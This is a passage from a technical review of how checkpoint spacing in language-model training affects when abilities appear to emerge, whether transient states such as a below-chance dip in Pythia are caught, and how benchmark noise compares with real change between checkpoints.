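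The first checkpoint also affects how much change a study finds afterwards. At the earliest usable OLMo 3 checkpoint, the persona vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction), and the similarity then rose steadily. The Apertus vectors drifted less, which the paper attributes to the checkpoint record starting later.

### What thinning did to infants' milestones

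One can measure how spacing alone alters dates and shapes by thinning a dense record. Adolph and colleagues did this with daily records of infant motor skills. Parents in 11 families noted every day whether their child had performed each of 32 skills, such as crawling, standing and walking. This gave 261 usable series, each tracking one skill in one infant. The researchers then kept only every second day, every third day and so on up to every 31st, using every possible starting day, and filled each gap with the last observation before it.

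In the daily records, only 15.7% of the series showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the infant switched between doing and not doing the skill at least three times, and in one case 72 times. Coarser sampling made most of this disappear:

| Spacing | Series that look like one abrupt change | Average number of switches | Average error in onset age | Onset dated too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
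| 1 day | 15.7% | 11.7 | 4.3 days* | – |
| 7 days | about 59% | 2.5 | 6.3 days | 34.3% |
| 30 or 31 days | 92.7% | 1.2 | 15.1 days | 59.0% |

*The researchers shuffled days within two-week blocks to create more test series, which adds some error even at daily spacing.

The loss of detail was steepest at the shortest intervals. One infant alternated between standing and not standing 21 times before standing reliably, while another started standing one day and stood every day after that. By the time the spacing between observations approached 14 days, the two infants' records looked the same.

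Wider spacing mostly made the estimated onset ages too late. At two-day spacing, 60% of the estimates were exactly right, and early and late errors were about equally common. As the spacing grew, late errors became more common but early ones did not. This happened because gaps were filled with the last observation, so a skill that appeared just after one visit looked absent until the next. The average error at 30-day spacing was 15 days, which is also close to the half of the spacing expected when a study reports the first positive observation. The largest error was 109 days.

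A persistence rule did not prevent this. Adolph and colleagues used a running score that added one point for each day with the skill and kept 80% of the previous day's total. Daily performance would bring the score close to 5, and they counted the skill as stable once the score passed 75% of that, which takes seven days in a row. They then dated the onset to the start of the rise. But in a weekly record, one observation of the skill is used to fill in the whole week that follows, so a single sighting can be enough to pass the threshold.

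Adolph and colleagues argue that the daily switches were not just errors by the parents, because most of the parents were trained researchers and the most likely mistake, continuing to tick a skill after seeing it once, would hide switches instead of creating them. They suggest that infants near the limit of their ability succeed on some days and fail on others. A model whose accuracy hovers around the threshold would produce the same kind of record.

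The percentages apply to infants and don't measure how often language models switch back and forth. But the direction of the effect carries over to models, because removing observations from a yes-or-no record can never add a switch. A thinned record therefore looks at least as step-like as the full one.

### Induction heads at two billion tokens

These limits matter for a finding about Pythia. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They followed several components, including induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that came after it. In most models, these heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. They concluded that components and abilities appear at similar token counts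 across model sizes.

Two billion tokens corresponds to step 954, and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Howe found almost no sign of induction at step 512 and a strong one at step 1,000 in five Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, which helps narrow the date.

If two models both first show induction heads at step 1,000, their true onsets can differ by almost 490 steps, or about a billion tokens, and the slower model may have needed nearly twice as much training. If one model first shows the heads at step 1,000 and the other at step 2,000, the true difference could be anywhere from one step to almost 1,500.

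The checkpoint spacing could also hide a steady trend in onset with model size. The largest model that Tigges and colleagues studied in this way has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the onset came 11% earlier with each doubling of model size, the smallest model could form induction heads just before step 1,000 and the largest around step 540, yet both would first show them at the same checkpoint. These limits are inferred from the checkpoint list, and Tigges and colleagues do not derive them.

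The broad conclusion still holds, because a tenfold difference between sizes would have been obvious. Aoyama and Wilcox, whom Howe cites, predict when induction heads form from settings such as batch size and context length. The Pythia models share these settings, which is another reason to expect the sizes to agree. Tigges and colleagues did find differences between sizes where learning was slow enough for the checkpoint schedule to show them. On a task that requires working out who receives an object in a sentence, models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest models learned at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

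The schedule limits claims about order more severely. The paper reports that name-mover heads, which copy the right name in that task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the behaviour they support was emerging or just before. Only three checkpoints fall in that range. If a head and a behaviour both appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, the data can't show which came first.

### Emergence points and precursors

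Several 2026 studies date onsets more carefully, but their checkpoint spacing varies widely. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the 50 PolyPythias runs, ten at each model size. They gave the model one prompt per task and defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which its most likely next token was correct. They reported the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one. Larger models tended to learn earlier, but runs of the same size learned at very different times, and some small models never learned a task at all.

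The midpoints have a standard error of 289 steps, which is precise enough to separate a run that learns at step 60,000 from one that learns at step 90,000. They are much less useful for tasks that most runs learn in the first few thousand steps. The runs that never learned would do so after the last checkpoint, if at all, and leaving them out of an average would make small models seem to learn faster than they do.

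To save computation, Baherwani and colleagues found each onset by binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, moved to the earlier or later half depending on the result, and repeated this until only two neighbouring checkpoints remained. For 154 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests. The search assumes that a model never loses a capability once it has it, which the group says it verified. If the assumption fails, the search still returns a date, but it may be the date of a later recovery instead of the first success.

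Howe trained new models to track them closely. In 30 runs of a two-layer model that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe also tracked a precursor, a head that attends to the previous token and that induction heads build on. The runs formed this precursor in almost the same order as they later acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977), a median of 975 steps beforehand. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

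Howe does not state how often the runs logged these measurements, but the leads fall on multiples of 25 steps, which suggests they were logged every 25 steps. At Pythia's 1,000-step spacing, the 30 runs would have shared three onset dates (6,000, 7,000 and 8,000), and most of the ranking would have been lost. The lead would have been better preserved, because a lead of 975 steps would nearly always appear as one checkpoint and a lead of 50 steps would nearly always appear as none.

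Public checkpoints can still show that a precursor comes first. At step 512, the Pythia models already had a clear previous-token head and hardly any induction. In OLMo 2, Howe found the precursor at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. He found copying at 21 billion. The precursor could have appeared anywhere from almost no tokens to about 21 billion tokens before copying did.

A reliable precursor might even help narrow an interval. Across 80 small runs with different settings, the precursor crossed its threshold at a median of 84% of the time it took induction to appear. Howe predicted that in five new runs induction would take 1.11 to 1.36 times as long to appear as the precursor, and in all five it did. If the same range held for Pythia, where the precursor had formed by step 512, induction would have appeared before about step 700. This is speculative, since Howe tested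 the range only on two-layer models trained on an artificial language.

Billa studied a different kind of precursor. Early in training, the number of dimensions that a model's internal states effectively use collapses and then recovers. At every checkpoint spacing in the study, the low point came before the skill appeared for the harder tasks, although coarser spacing could move the estimated low point by a few hundred steps.

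This evidence is weaker than it may seem because checkpoint density varied with model size. Billa used 206 checkpoints for the two smallest models and 76 for the next, but never removed checkpoints from a single run to test whether the order changed. The result is plausible mainly because the events were far apart. The collapse took place within the first 1,000 steps, while the models learned the medium-difficulty versions of the hard tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900. An error of a few hundred steps can't reverse that order, but it could for the easiest versions, some of which the models learned by step 500. Across all three difficulty levels, Billa reports that the precursor came first in only 89% of cases at two of the model sizes.

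Billa's largest reported lead also depends on the definition of onset. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the collapse and recovery preceded success on a logic task by roughly 49,000 steps, which matches the gap between steps 1,000 and 50,000. Accuracy was zero at step 10,000 and 24% at step 50,000, so if onset means the first sign of success, the lead could be as short as about 9,000 steps. Under the 50% rule that Billa used for the small models, the model had barely acquired the skill by the end of the run.

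### How sudden is sudden?

If a measure is at its old level at one checkpoint and at its new level at the next, the change took at most the number of steps between them, and it may have taken only one. Setting a lower limit on the duration requires at least two checkpoints with intermediate values. If checkpoints are d steps apart and k of them show intermediate values, the change lasted between (k − 1)d and (k + 1)d steps.

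Slow changes can look abrupt. If checkpoints are d steps apart, a steady rise lasting w steps, with w less than d, falls entirely between two checkpoints with probability 1 − w/d. At 1,000-step spacing, a rise lasting 700 steps will look like a single jump 30% of the time. If a researcher keeps only every fifth checkpoint, the gap grows to 5,000 steps, and even a rise lasting 3,000 steps has a 40% chance of looking like a single jump.

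Baherwani and colleagues call emergence abrupt because the probability of the correct token stays very low and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. After step 1,000, such a jump took at most 2.1 billion tokens of training. They also copied attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others) from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, which recovered much of the ability. This is good evidence that attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked, but it does not show how quickly the model learned them.

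Their smaller experiments give a tighter limit. In a one-layer model trained on an artificial task, they compared attention at steps 2,500 and 3,000, before and after a drop in the loss. Between those steps, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant positions, so the change took no more than 500 steps.

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on what the researcher measures. Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts because different prompts for the same task succeeded at different times. An average over many prompts would rise more gradually, even if performance on each one jumped. Accuracy can instead make a gradual improvement look sudden, because it may not rise until the correct answer becomes more probable than the alternatives. In Billa's small models, log-probability rose long before accuracy did.

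Checkpoints used to study changes after pretraining can be a whole training stage apart. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested OLMo 3 after each of three stages of post-training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. The "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors lost much of their effect only after the second stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The comparison identifies the stage responsible, but without a checkpoint inside that stage, it can't show whether the effect collapsed in the first few steps or faded evenly throughout.

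The horizontal axis of a plot can change the impression again. Many training plots use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the step count takes up the same width. Mathematically, the slope on such an axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number:

dy / d(ln t) = t · dy/dt.

On a logarithmic axis, the same rate of change per step looks 100 times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 1,000. On a linear axis covering the whole Pythia run, the gap from step 512 to step 1,000 takes up 0.3% of the width, so almost any change within it looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, that gap takes up nearly 6%, about as much as a change that lasts from step 70,000 to step 140,000, almost half of the run. Giving the duration both in steps and as a ratio of step counts avoids the ambiguity. The early change lasts at most 488 steps and the late one 70,000,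 but each covers about one doubling of the step count.

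## States that come and go between checkpoints

A transient is a behaviour or structure that appears during training and is gone before the run ends. It can begin and end between two checkpoints, so a coarse schedule can miss it entirely. If a model learns a skill for good, a coarse schedule can only misdate the onset, because every later checkpoint will have the skill. A state that looks permanent in a short run can turn out to be a transient in a longer one.

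### The chance of catching a transient

Suppose that checkpoints are d steps apart, that a state lasts L steps, and that it is equally likely to begin at any point in a gap. If L is at least d, a checkpoint must fall within the state. If L is smaller, the state contains a checkpoint only if it begins during the last L steps of a gap. The probability of catching it is therefore

P = min(1, L/d).

If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, a state that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of appearing in one. Keeping only every fifth checkpoint lowers the chance to 6%.

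On a logarithmic schedule with ratio r, the chance also depends on when the state begins. Checkpoints are ln r apart on a logarithmic axis, and a state that begins at step a covers a length of ln(1 + L/a), so

P = min(1, ln(1 + L/a) / ln r).

If checkpoints are saved at steps that double each time, they are certain to catch a state that begins at step 300 and lasts 300 steps. The chance of catching a state of the same length falls to 14% if it begins at step 3,000 and to 1.4% if it begins at step 30,000.

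| Length of the state | Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart | Checkpoints 5,000 steps apart | Doubling schedule, state begins at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 5% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 300 steps | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 steps | 100% | 20% | 14% |
| 5,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 58% |

A single reading is weak evidence of a transient state, since one faulty checkpoint file, like Pythia-1B's at step 116,000, would look the same. If checkpoints are d steps apart, a state must last at least k·d steps to guarantee k readings. On a logarithmic schedule, where each checkpoint's step count is r times the previous one, the state must last long enough for the step count to grow by a factor of r^k. Pythia's 1,000-step spacing guarantees three readings only for states that last at least 3,000 steps, or about 6.3 billion tokens.

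Coarse schedules also overrepresent long transients. Suppose a run contains equal numbers of 100-step and 900-step transients. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart catch 10% of the short ones and 90% of the long ones, so the average length of those caught is 820 steps, although the true average is 500. Weighting each observed transient by d/L, the checkpoint spacing divided by the transient's length, would correct this, but a researcher rarely knows L. A state that appears at just one checkpoint could have lasted anywhere from one step to almost 2d.

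The share of training that a model spends in transient states is easier to estimate than the number or length of those states. If 5% of evenly spaced checkpoints show a dip in some skill, dips probably took up about 5% of the run, but there may have been a few long dips or many short ones.

The observed depth of a dip is a lower bound on its true depth, because no checkpoint can be lower than the true minimum. If a V-shaped dip lasts W steps and checkpoints are d steps apart, with d no larger than W, the nearest checkpoint is on average d/4 steps from the bottom. The observed depth then averages 1 − d/(2W) of the true depth. A 2,000-step dip sampled every 1,000 steps would show 75% of its true depth on average and 50% in the worst case. All of this assumes exact measurements, since picking the lowest of several noisy readings can exaggerate the depth.

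### The dip below chance in Pythia

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a transient that Pythia's checkpoint schedule barely resolves. They gave models unfinished sentences in which one name appears twice and another once. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears once. They measured how often the model scored the correct name above the other, so guessing would give 50%.

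Accuracy began near chance, fell well below it and later rose to nearly 100%. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor. It was at step 2,000 in the released models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Pythia model | Floor | Accuracy at the floor | Accuracy after transplanting one mature head | Share of the gap closed |
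|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | step 2,000 | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410M | step 2,000 | 29.3% | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1B | step 1,000 | 36.3% | 81.0% | 41% |

The 160M model's loss on a fixed sample of text from the Pile showed no sign of the dip, falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip concerns only the choice between the two names. At the lowest point of the dip, the model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct one 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its most likely next word was neither.

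The dip also appears in other runs and with other sentences. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more 160M runs from PolyPythias, which differed from the original in random seed, data order or initial weights. All nine fell below chance, with floors between 14.7% and 36.3%, averaging 27.7%. The released 160M model scored 34.2% on new names and sentence patterns. To check that they had not picked an unlucky reading, they chose the lowest checkpoint with one set of names and measured it with another, which led to the same checkpoint.

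The estimated length of the dip depends on the test. With names two tokens long, the 160M model answered 7.5% of prompts correctly at step 2,000 and still only 26.7% at step 3,000, so by that measure the dip lasted at least 1,000 steps. The 27-checkpoint grid, which skips step 2,000, misses the two smaller models' lowest accuracy.

#### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two computations that develop at different times. They first looked for attention heads that pushed the model towards the wrong name. At the lowest point of the dip in the released 160M model, they selected 21 of its 144 heads and replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. This improved the model's relative score for the correct name, and the same procedure had the same effect in the two larger models.

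They then changed only the information these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing that name with another. The heads' output shifted towards the substitute. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, since the output of heads that merely favoured whichever name occurred twice would not have shifted this way.

In the finished model, another head counteracts the copying by lowering the score of the repeated name. In the 160M model, the share of attention that the main suppressing head puts on the second mention of that name rose from 0.9% at the floor to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Most of the change took place between two consecutive checkpoints, so its speed is unknown.

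To test whether the missing suppression caused the errors, Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final weights into the floor checkpoint and changed nothing else. The transplant closed 35 to 68% of the gap between the floor and the end of training, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by up to 16 left the 160M model below chance, so the head had not yet learned the right computation.

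Other models show related dips, but there is less evidence about their cause. OLMo-1B scored 43.7% at step 1,000, or about 4 billion tokens, and 100% at the end of training. A single early reading can't show how deep its dip was or how long it lasted.

Dahiya and Blondin also trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences from the naming task. When 5% or 15% of the training sequences came from the task, accuracy fell below chance and then recovered in all three runs at each rate. At 30%, accuracy was already above chance at the first test after training began. They found no dip at that rate, but they would have missed one that ended before the first test.

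#### A second run, saved every 50 steps

Dahiya and Blondin's rerun of the 160M model saved checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, and accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. If the curve was smooth there, the true minimum lies between steps 2,800 and 2,900, a range 20 times narrower than the released checkpoints allow.

The official model may also have reached its minimum near step 2,850, but its checkpoints are too far apart to confirm it. The lowest checkpoint is at step 2,000 and its neighbours are at 1,000 and 3,000, so the minimum of a smooth dip could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

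The retrained model is also a different run. According to its model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), its loss differed from the official model's by 0.287 at step 1,000. The official loss fell by about 0.59, roughly twice that difference, over the next 1,000 steps. From step 2,000 on, the two losses stayed within 0.056 of each other, so the runs were furthest apart just before or during the period in question. One dense run isn't enough to measure how much the floor varies between runs, and the nine PolyPythias runs can't be used either, because their checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart.

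The dense run does support the order of events, with copying before suppression. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800. Dahiya and Blondin did not test for this at any earlier checkpoint, so copying may have begun sooner. A group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

The evidence for particular copying heads is weaker in the retrained model than in the official one. Dahiya and Blondin compared their selected heads with 200 sets of similar heads. In the official model, replacing the selected heads improved the score difference by 1.092, while replacing any other set improved it by at most 0.056. In the retrained model, replacing the selected heads improved it by 0.319, and replacing the best of the other sets improved it by 0.316.

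### In-context learning that fades

Some transient states last so long that checkpoint spacing hardly matters, and researchers miss them because they stop training too soon. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can be one of these states. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

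The researchers trained small models to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a final image to label. The model could find a matching image in the input and copy its label, or it could memorise which label went with which character, since the pairings never changed during training. To measure the first strategy, they gave the characters new labels at random, which made memorised pairings useless.

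Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Accuracy on a test of in-context learning rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning looked permanent. Saving more checkpoints in that shorter run would not have revealed the decline.

The decline appeared at every model depth they tried. It was slower when the models had more kinds of character to learn, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as they trained. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that the variety of natural language may delay the decline there.

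Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found a related short-lived ability in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Pythia-1.4B puzzles of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …", where the answer is Z. In some puzzles, they replaced X with a token the model had never seen, represented by random numbers. Accuracy on these puzzles rose early and then fell below chance, while accuracy with familiar letters climbed to nearly 100%.

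Spacing does limit the result here. Anand and colleagues tested step 0 and then every 5,000th step from 1,000 to 141,000. The true peak could be up to 5,000 steps before or after the highest reading, and it may have been higher. Testing the published checkpoints in between could narrow that 10,000-step range to about 2,000 steps without any new training.

### Facts that jump and decay

Models can learn and forget individual facts much faster. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and added short passages about invented people and events to the training data. In their main experiments, they inserted each passage, or a paraphrase, ten times at intervals of 100 steps. They measured the log-probability of key phrases after every training step.

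Each exposure produced a quick rise followed by a decline. The rise took several steps because the optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over later updates, so Chang and colleagues looked for the peak within 50 steps. The model kept part of each gain, and these parts added up over repeated exposures. After the last exposure, the retained share of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between 10 and 20 steps after the peak as between 1,000 and 2,000.

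All ten exposures would fit between two Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and those checkpoints would show a single gain. If the exposures continued every 100 steps, each checkpoint would come at the same point in the cycle of rise and decline, because 1,000 is a multiple of 100. The plot would then show a smooth climb, which is another case of aliasing. Facts recur irregularly in ordinary training data, but at this spacing there is only a 5% chance that a checkpoint falls in the 50 steps after a given exposure. Averaging over many facts also smooths out the jumps, even with a checkpoint at every step.

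Checkpoint timing can also affect comparisons between kinds of training data. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot the copies faster, and by step 2,000 the gains were about equal. A checkpoint saved just after the last exposure would therefore show a larger gain from the copies, while one saved 1,000 steps later would show little difference.

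*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern with ordinary checkpoints. It inserted documents into the training data of an OLMo 2 model and compared the model with a control run. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart showed that the effect jumped after each insertion and then declined, to 68% of its highest reading after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Someone who looked only at the end of training might conclude that the model did not forget a single exposure over 45 billion further tokens.

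The first reading came 495 steps after the exposure on average, so it missed the peak. The study therefore treats its percentages as upper bounds on how much the model retained. If we take the middle of each range, the effect fell by about 13 to 17 percentage points with every doubling of the time since exposure, which roughly fits the straight line Chang and colleagues found. If the effect also faded at that rate between 50 steps after exposure and the first reading, the true peak would be about one and a half times the first reading, and the share left after 12,000 to 16,000 steps would be nearer 12% than 19%. This is a rough extrapolation from one study to another.

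Counts of learned facts have the same problem. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and counted a fact as learned if the model gained it between the two and as forgotten if the model lost it. A fact that the model gained and then lost between the same two checkpoints counts as neither.

Steady progress across checkpoints can depend on continued exposure to the same material. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an algorithm adjusted the number of inserted paraphrases every 1,000 steps to keep a measure of the model's knowledge close to a target. A curve through those measurements shows the net effect of learning and forgetting, but not how much the model would retain if the paraphrases stopped.

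Chang and colleagues suggest that some facts never accumulate because the model forgets each exposure before the next one arrives. A checkpoint would show such a fact only if the model had trained on it recently. If the fact is detectable for 2,000 steps after each exposure and recurs every 20,000, about 10% of checkpoints will show it, whatever the spacing. Researchers who test only the final checkpoint could mistake the most recently seen facts for the best-learned ones.

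### Whether a vanished state matters

States that disappear before the end of training matter for understanding how the final mechanism formed, when to stop training and which abilities a model has lost. Someone who only wants to know how the finished model works can reasonably ignore them. Dahiya and Blondin's models, for example, end up choosing the right name almost every time, and anyone can study the heads responsible without knowing about the dip.

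The best evidence about formation comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer model. The model's final strategy was a hybrid that uses memorised pairings of images and labels but also requires the correct label to appear in the input.

They then replaced each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training. For checkpoints after the first stage of learning, this hardly changed the model's behaviour. The second layer had stayed much the same while the first layer changed its role, so the final strategy still used half of the mechanism behind in-context learning. In-context learning also depended on the hybrid strategy. A model trained only on data that required in-context learning struggled to learn it, but learned quickly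 when the researchers gave it the second layer from a model that had already moved on to the hybrid strategy.

When the researchers trained a model on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy, its second layer could support in-context learning only if they took it from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. This ability was itself transient, and a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would have missed it.

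*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It argues that before a model finishes fitting its training tasks, it holds a simplified version of the solution that will memorise them, and that this version also works on new tasks. Both accounts connect the temporary ability to the final mechanism, but this one treats the ability as an early form of that mechanism.

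The link is less clear for the naming task. Dahiya and Blondin show that copying comes first, but not why. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. They say that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

Singh and colleagues (2023) found that stopping training at the right time was the only effective way to keep both in-context learning and memorised knowledge in their models. The training loss did not show when to stop, because it was still falling. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a set of documents for 100 passes. Recall of facts from those documents peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting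 the text.

The dip in Pythia matters less for deciding when to release a model, since it comes about 1% of the way through the run. It could still affect small trial runs. A researcher who compared two datasets by training on each for 2,000 steps might conclude that one made the model worse at the naming task, when it had only made the dip happen earlier.

A lost ability can also leave a weakness in the finished model. Anand and colleagues connect the decline they found to the odd behaviour of language models on tokens that rarely appeared in training. They restored the ability in a finished model, GPT-2 large, by training it for 2,000 more steps with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random representations. Accuracy on puzzles with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy on ordinary puzzles fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

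## Separating change from noise between neighbouring checkpoints

The calculations for transients mostly treated each measurement as exact. But a score can drop by a point and recover at the next checkpoint even if the model has not become worse. To judge whether such a dip is real, a researcher needs to know how much neighbouring scores differ by chance.

### Why two checkpoints score differently

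A score can change between checkpoints because the model has changed in a lasting way, for instance by learning a skill. It can also change because each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so a checkpoint saved a few steps later might score differently without any lasting gain or loss. A third possible cause is error in the test. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) call the fluctuation of the weights "parameter instability" and the test error "evaluation instability".

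The error in a test score has two parts, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises when a model picks its answers partly at random, so the same checkpoint can answer the same question differently on a second try. Data noise arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained.

More checkpoints help with some of these problems but not others:

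| Cause of a difference | Do more checkpoints help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Yes, they narrow down when it happened | – |
| Fluctuation of the weights | Yes, if their scores are averaged | Averaging the weights |
| Randomly chosen answers | Yes, if their scores are averaged | Several answers per question at each checkpoint |
| Limited set of questions | No, if every checkpoint gets the same questions | More questions |
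| Luck of one training run | No | More runs with different seeds |

### Noise does not shrink with the gap

Suppose two neighbouring checkpoints have true scores m₁ and m₂, and each measured score y contains an independent error with mean zero and variance v. The expected squared difference between the measured scores is

E[(y₂ − y₁)²] = (m₂ − m₁)² + 2v.

The measured difference between two neighbouring checkpoints combines the true change with the measurement errors at both checkpoints. As the checkpoints get closer together, the true change shrinks but the contribution from the errors stays the same.

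If a model's true score rises steadily by 20 points over Pythia's 143,000 steps, it rises by 0.14 points between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. If each score has a standard error of 0.5 points (v = 0.25), real change contributes 0.14² = 0.02 to the expected squared difference between those checkpoints, and noise contributes 2v = 0.5. Real change therefore accounts for about 4% of the total. The two contributions are equal when the checkpoints are about 5,100 steps apart.

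Adding up the sizes of the differences makes the problem worse. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, the average size of the difference between two measurements of an unchanging model is 2s/√π, or 0.56 points for s = 0.5. A researcher who measures such a model at step 0 and every 1,000 steps up to 143,000 gets 143 differences, whose sizes sum to about 80 points of apparent movement. Keeping only every fifth checkpoint leaves 28 differences and about 16 points. In both cases, the first and last scores differ by only about 0.56 points on average. Noise inflates path lengths, which add up distances between checkpoints, in a similar way, and noisy scores can also make a set of selected neurons appear to change.

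This example assumes independent errors, as when each checkpoint is tested on a new set of questions. If the errors have correlation ρ, the noise term becomes 2v(1 − ρ). Weight fluctuations can persist for many steps, so two checkpoints saved very close together may share most of their error.

Using the same questions at every checkpoint also correlates the errors in the scores. Suppose a model scores about 50% on 1,000 questions. With fresh questions each time, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. With the same questions, only those whose answers switch between right and wrong affect the difference. If 10% switch, in equal numbers each way, the standard error is 1 point. The choice of questions may still make the overall score too high or too low, and testing more checkpoints on the same questions won't correct that.

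### How much benchmark scores fluctuate

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured score fluctuations on 30 benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

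They then asked whether these fluctuations could serve as a proxy for differences between training runs, which take far more compute to measure. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Researchers can therefore use a single run to identify noisy benchmarks, but not to determine how a particular result would change with another seed.

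A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the models it compares have widely different scores. Heineman and colleagues defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the mean score, and noise as the standard deviation of a run's scores over its last checkpoints divided by their mean. They used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often a benchmark's small-model scores identified the better dataset (R² = 0.63), but neither measure did so alone.

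*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps, and more often at the start. Scores rose over the long run but kept fluctuating in every task category except machine translation. The models' answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training.

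In the last 20% of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the overall score averaged 47.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. For multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation was 2.9 points. Across three task categories, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next (the mean total variation) did not consistently fall as models got larger.

A standard deviation taken over a stretch of training includes real progress as well as noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines tests of a tool for analysing models' internals, warns of this in its own measurements. A steady 2-point rise over the last fifth of a run would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.58 points, about as large as the overall figure that Nishida and colleagues report. Mean total variation is much less sensitive to a slow rise, because 2 points spread over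 100 gaps between checkpoints add at most 0.02 points to each.

### One checkpoint or an average of six

Fluctuations like these can reverse a study's conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models benefit from a short first phase of training on artificial data. In the main version, the model trained on sequences of interleaved brackets for 500 steps, followed by 10,000 steps of ordinary training. Earlier work had suggested that the first phase teaches models about structure in a way that later helps with grammar.

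The group made 12 comparisons of models with and without this phase, covering three sizes and four mixtures of training data. They calculated each effect both from the checkpoint at step 10,000 and as an average over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to 10,000. The grammar benchmark, BLiMP, tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. The downstream score is an average over ten tasks such as reading comprehension and science questions.

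| | Grammar (BLiMP) | Downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the two estimates had opposite signs | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Average distance between the two estimates | 1.50 points | 0.54 points |

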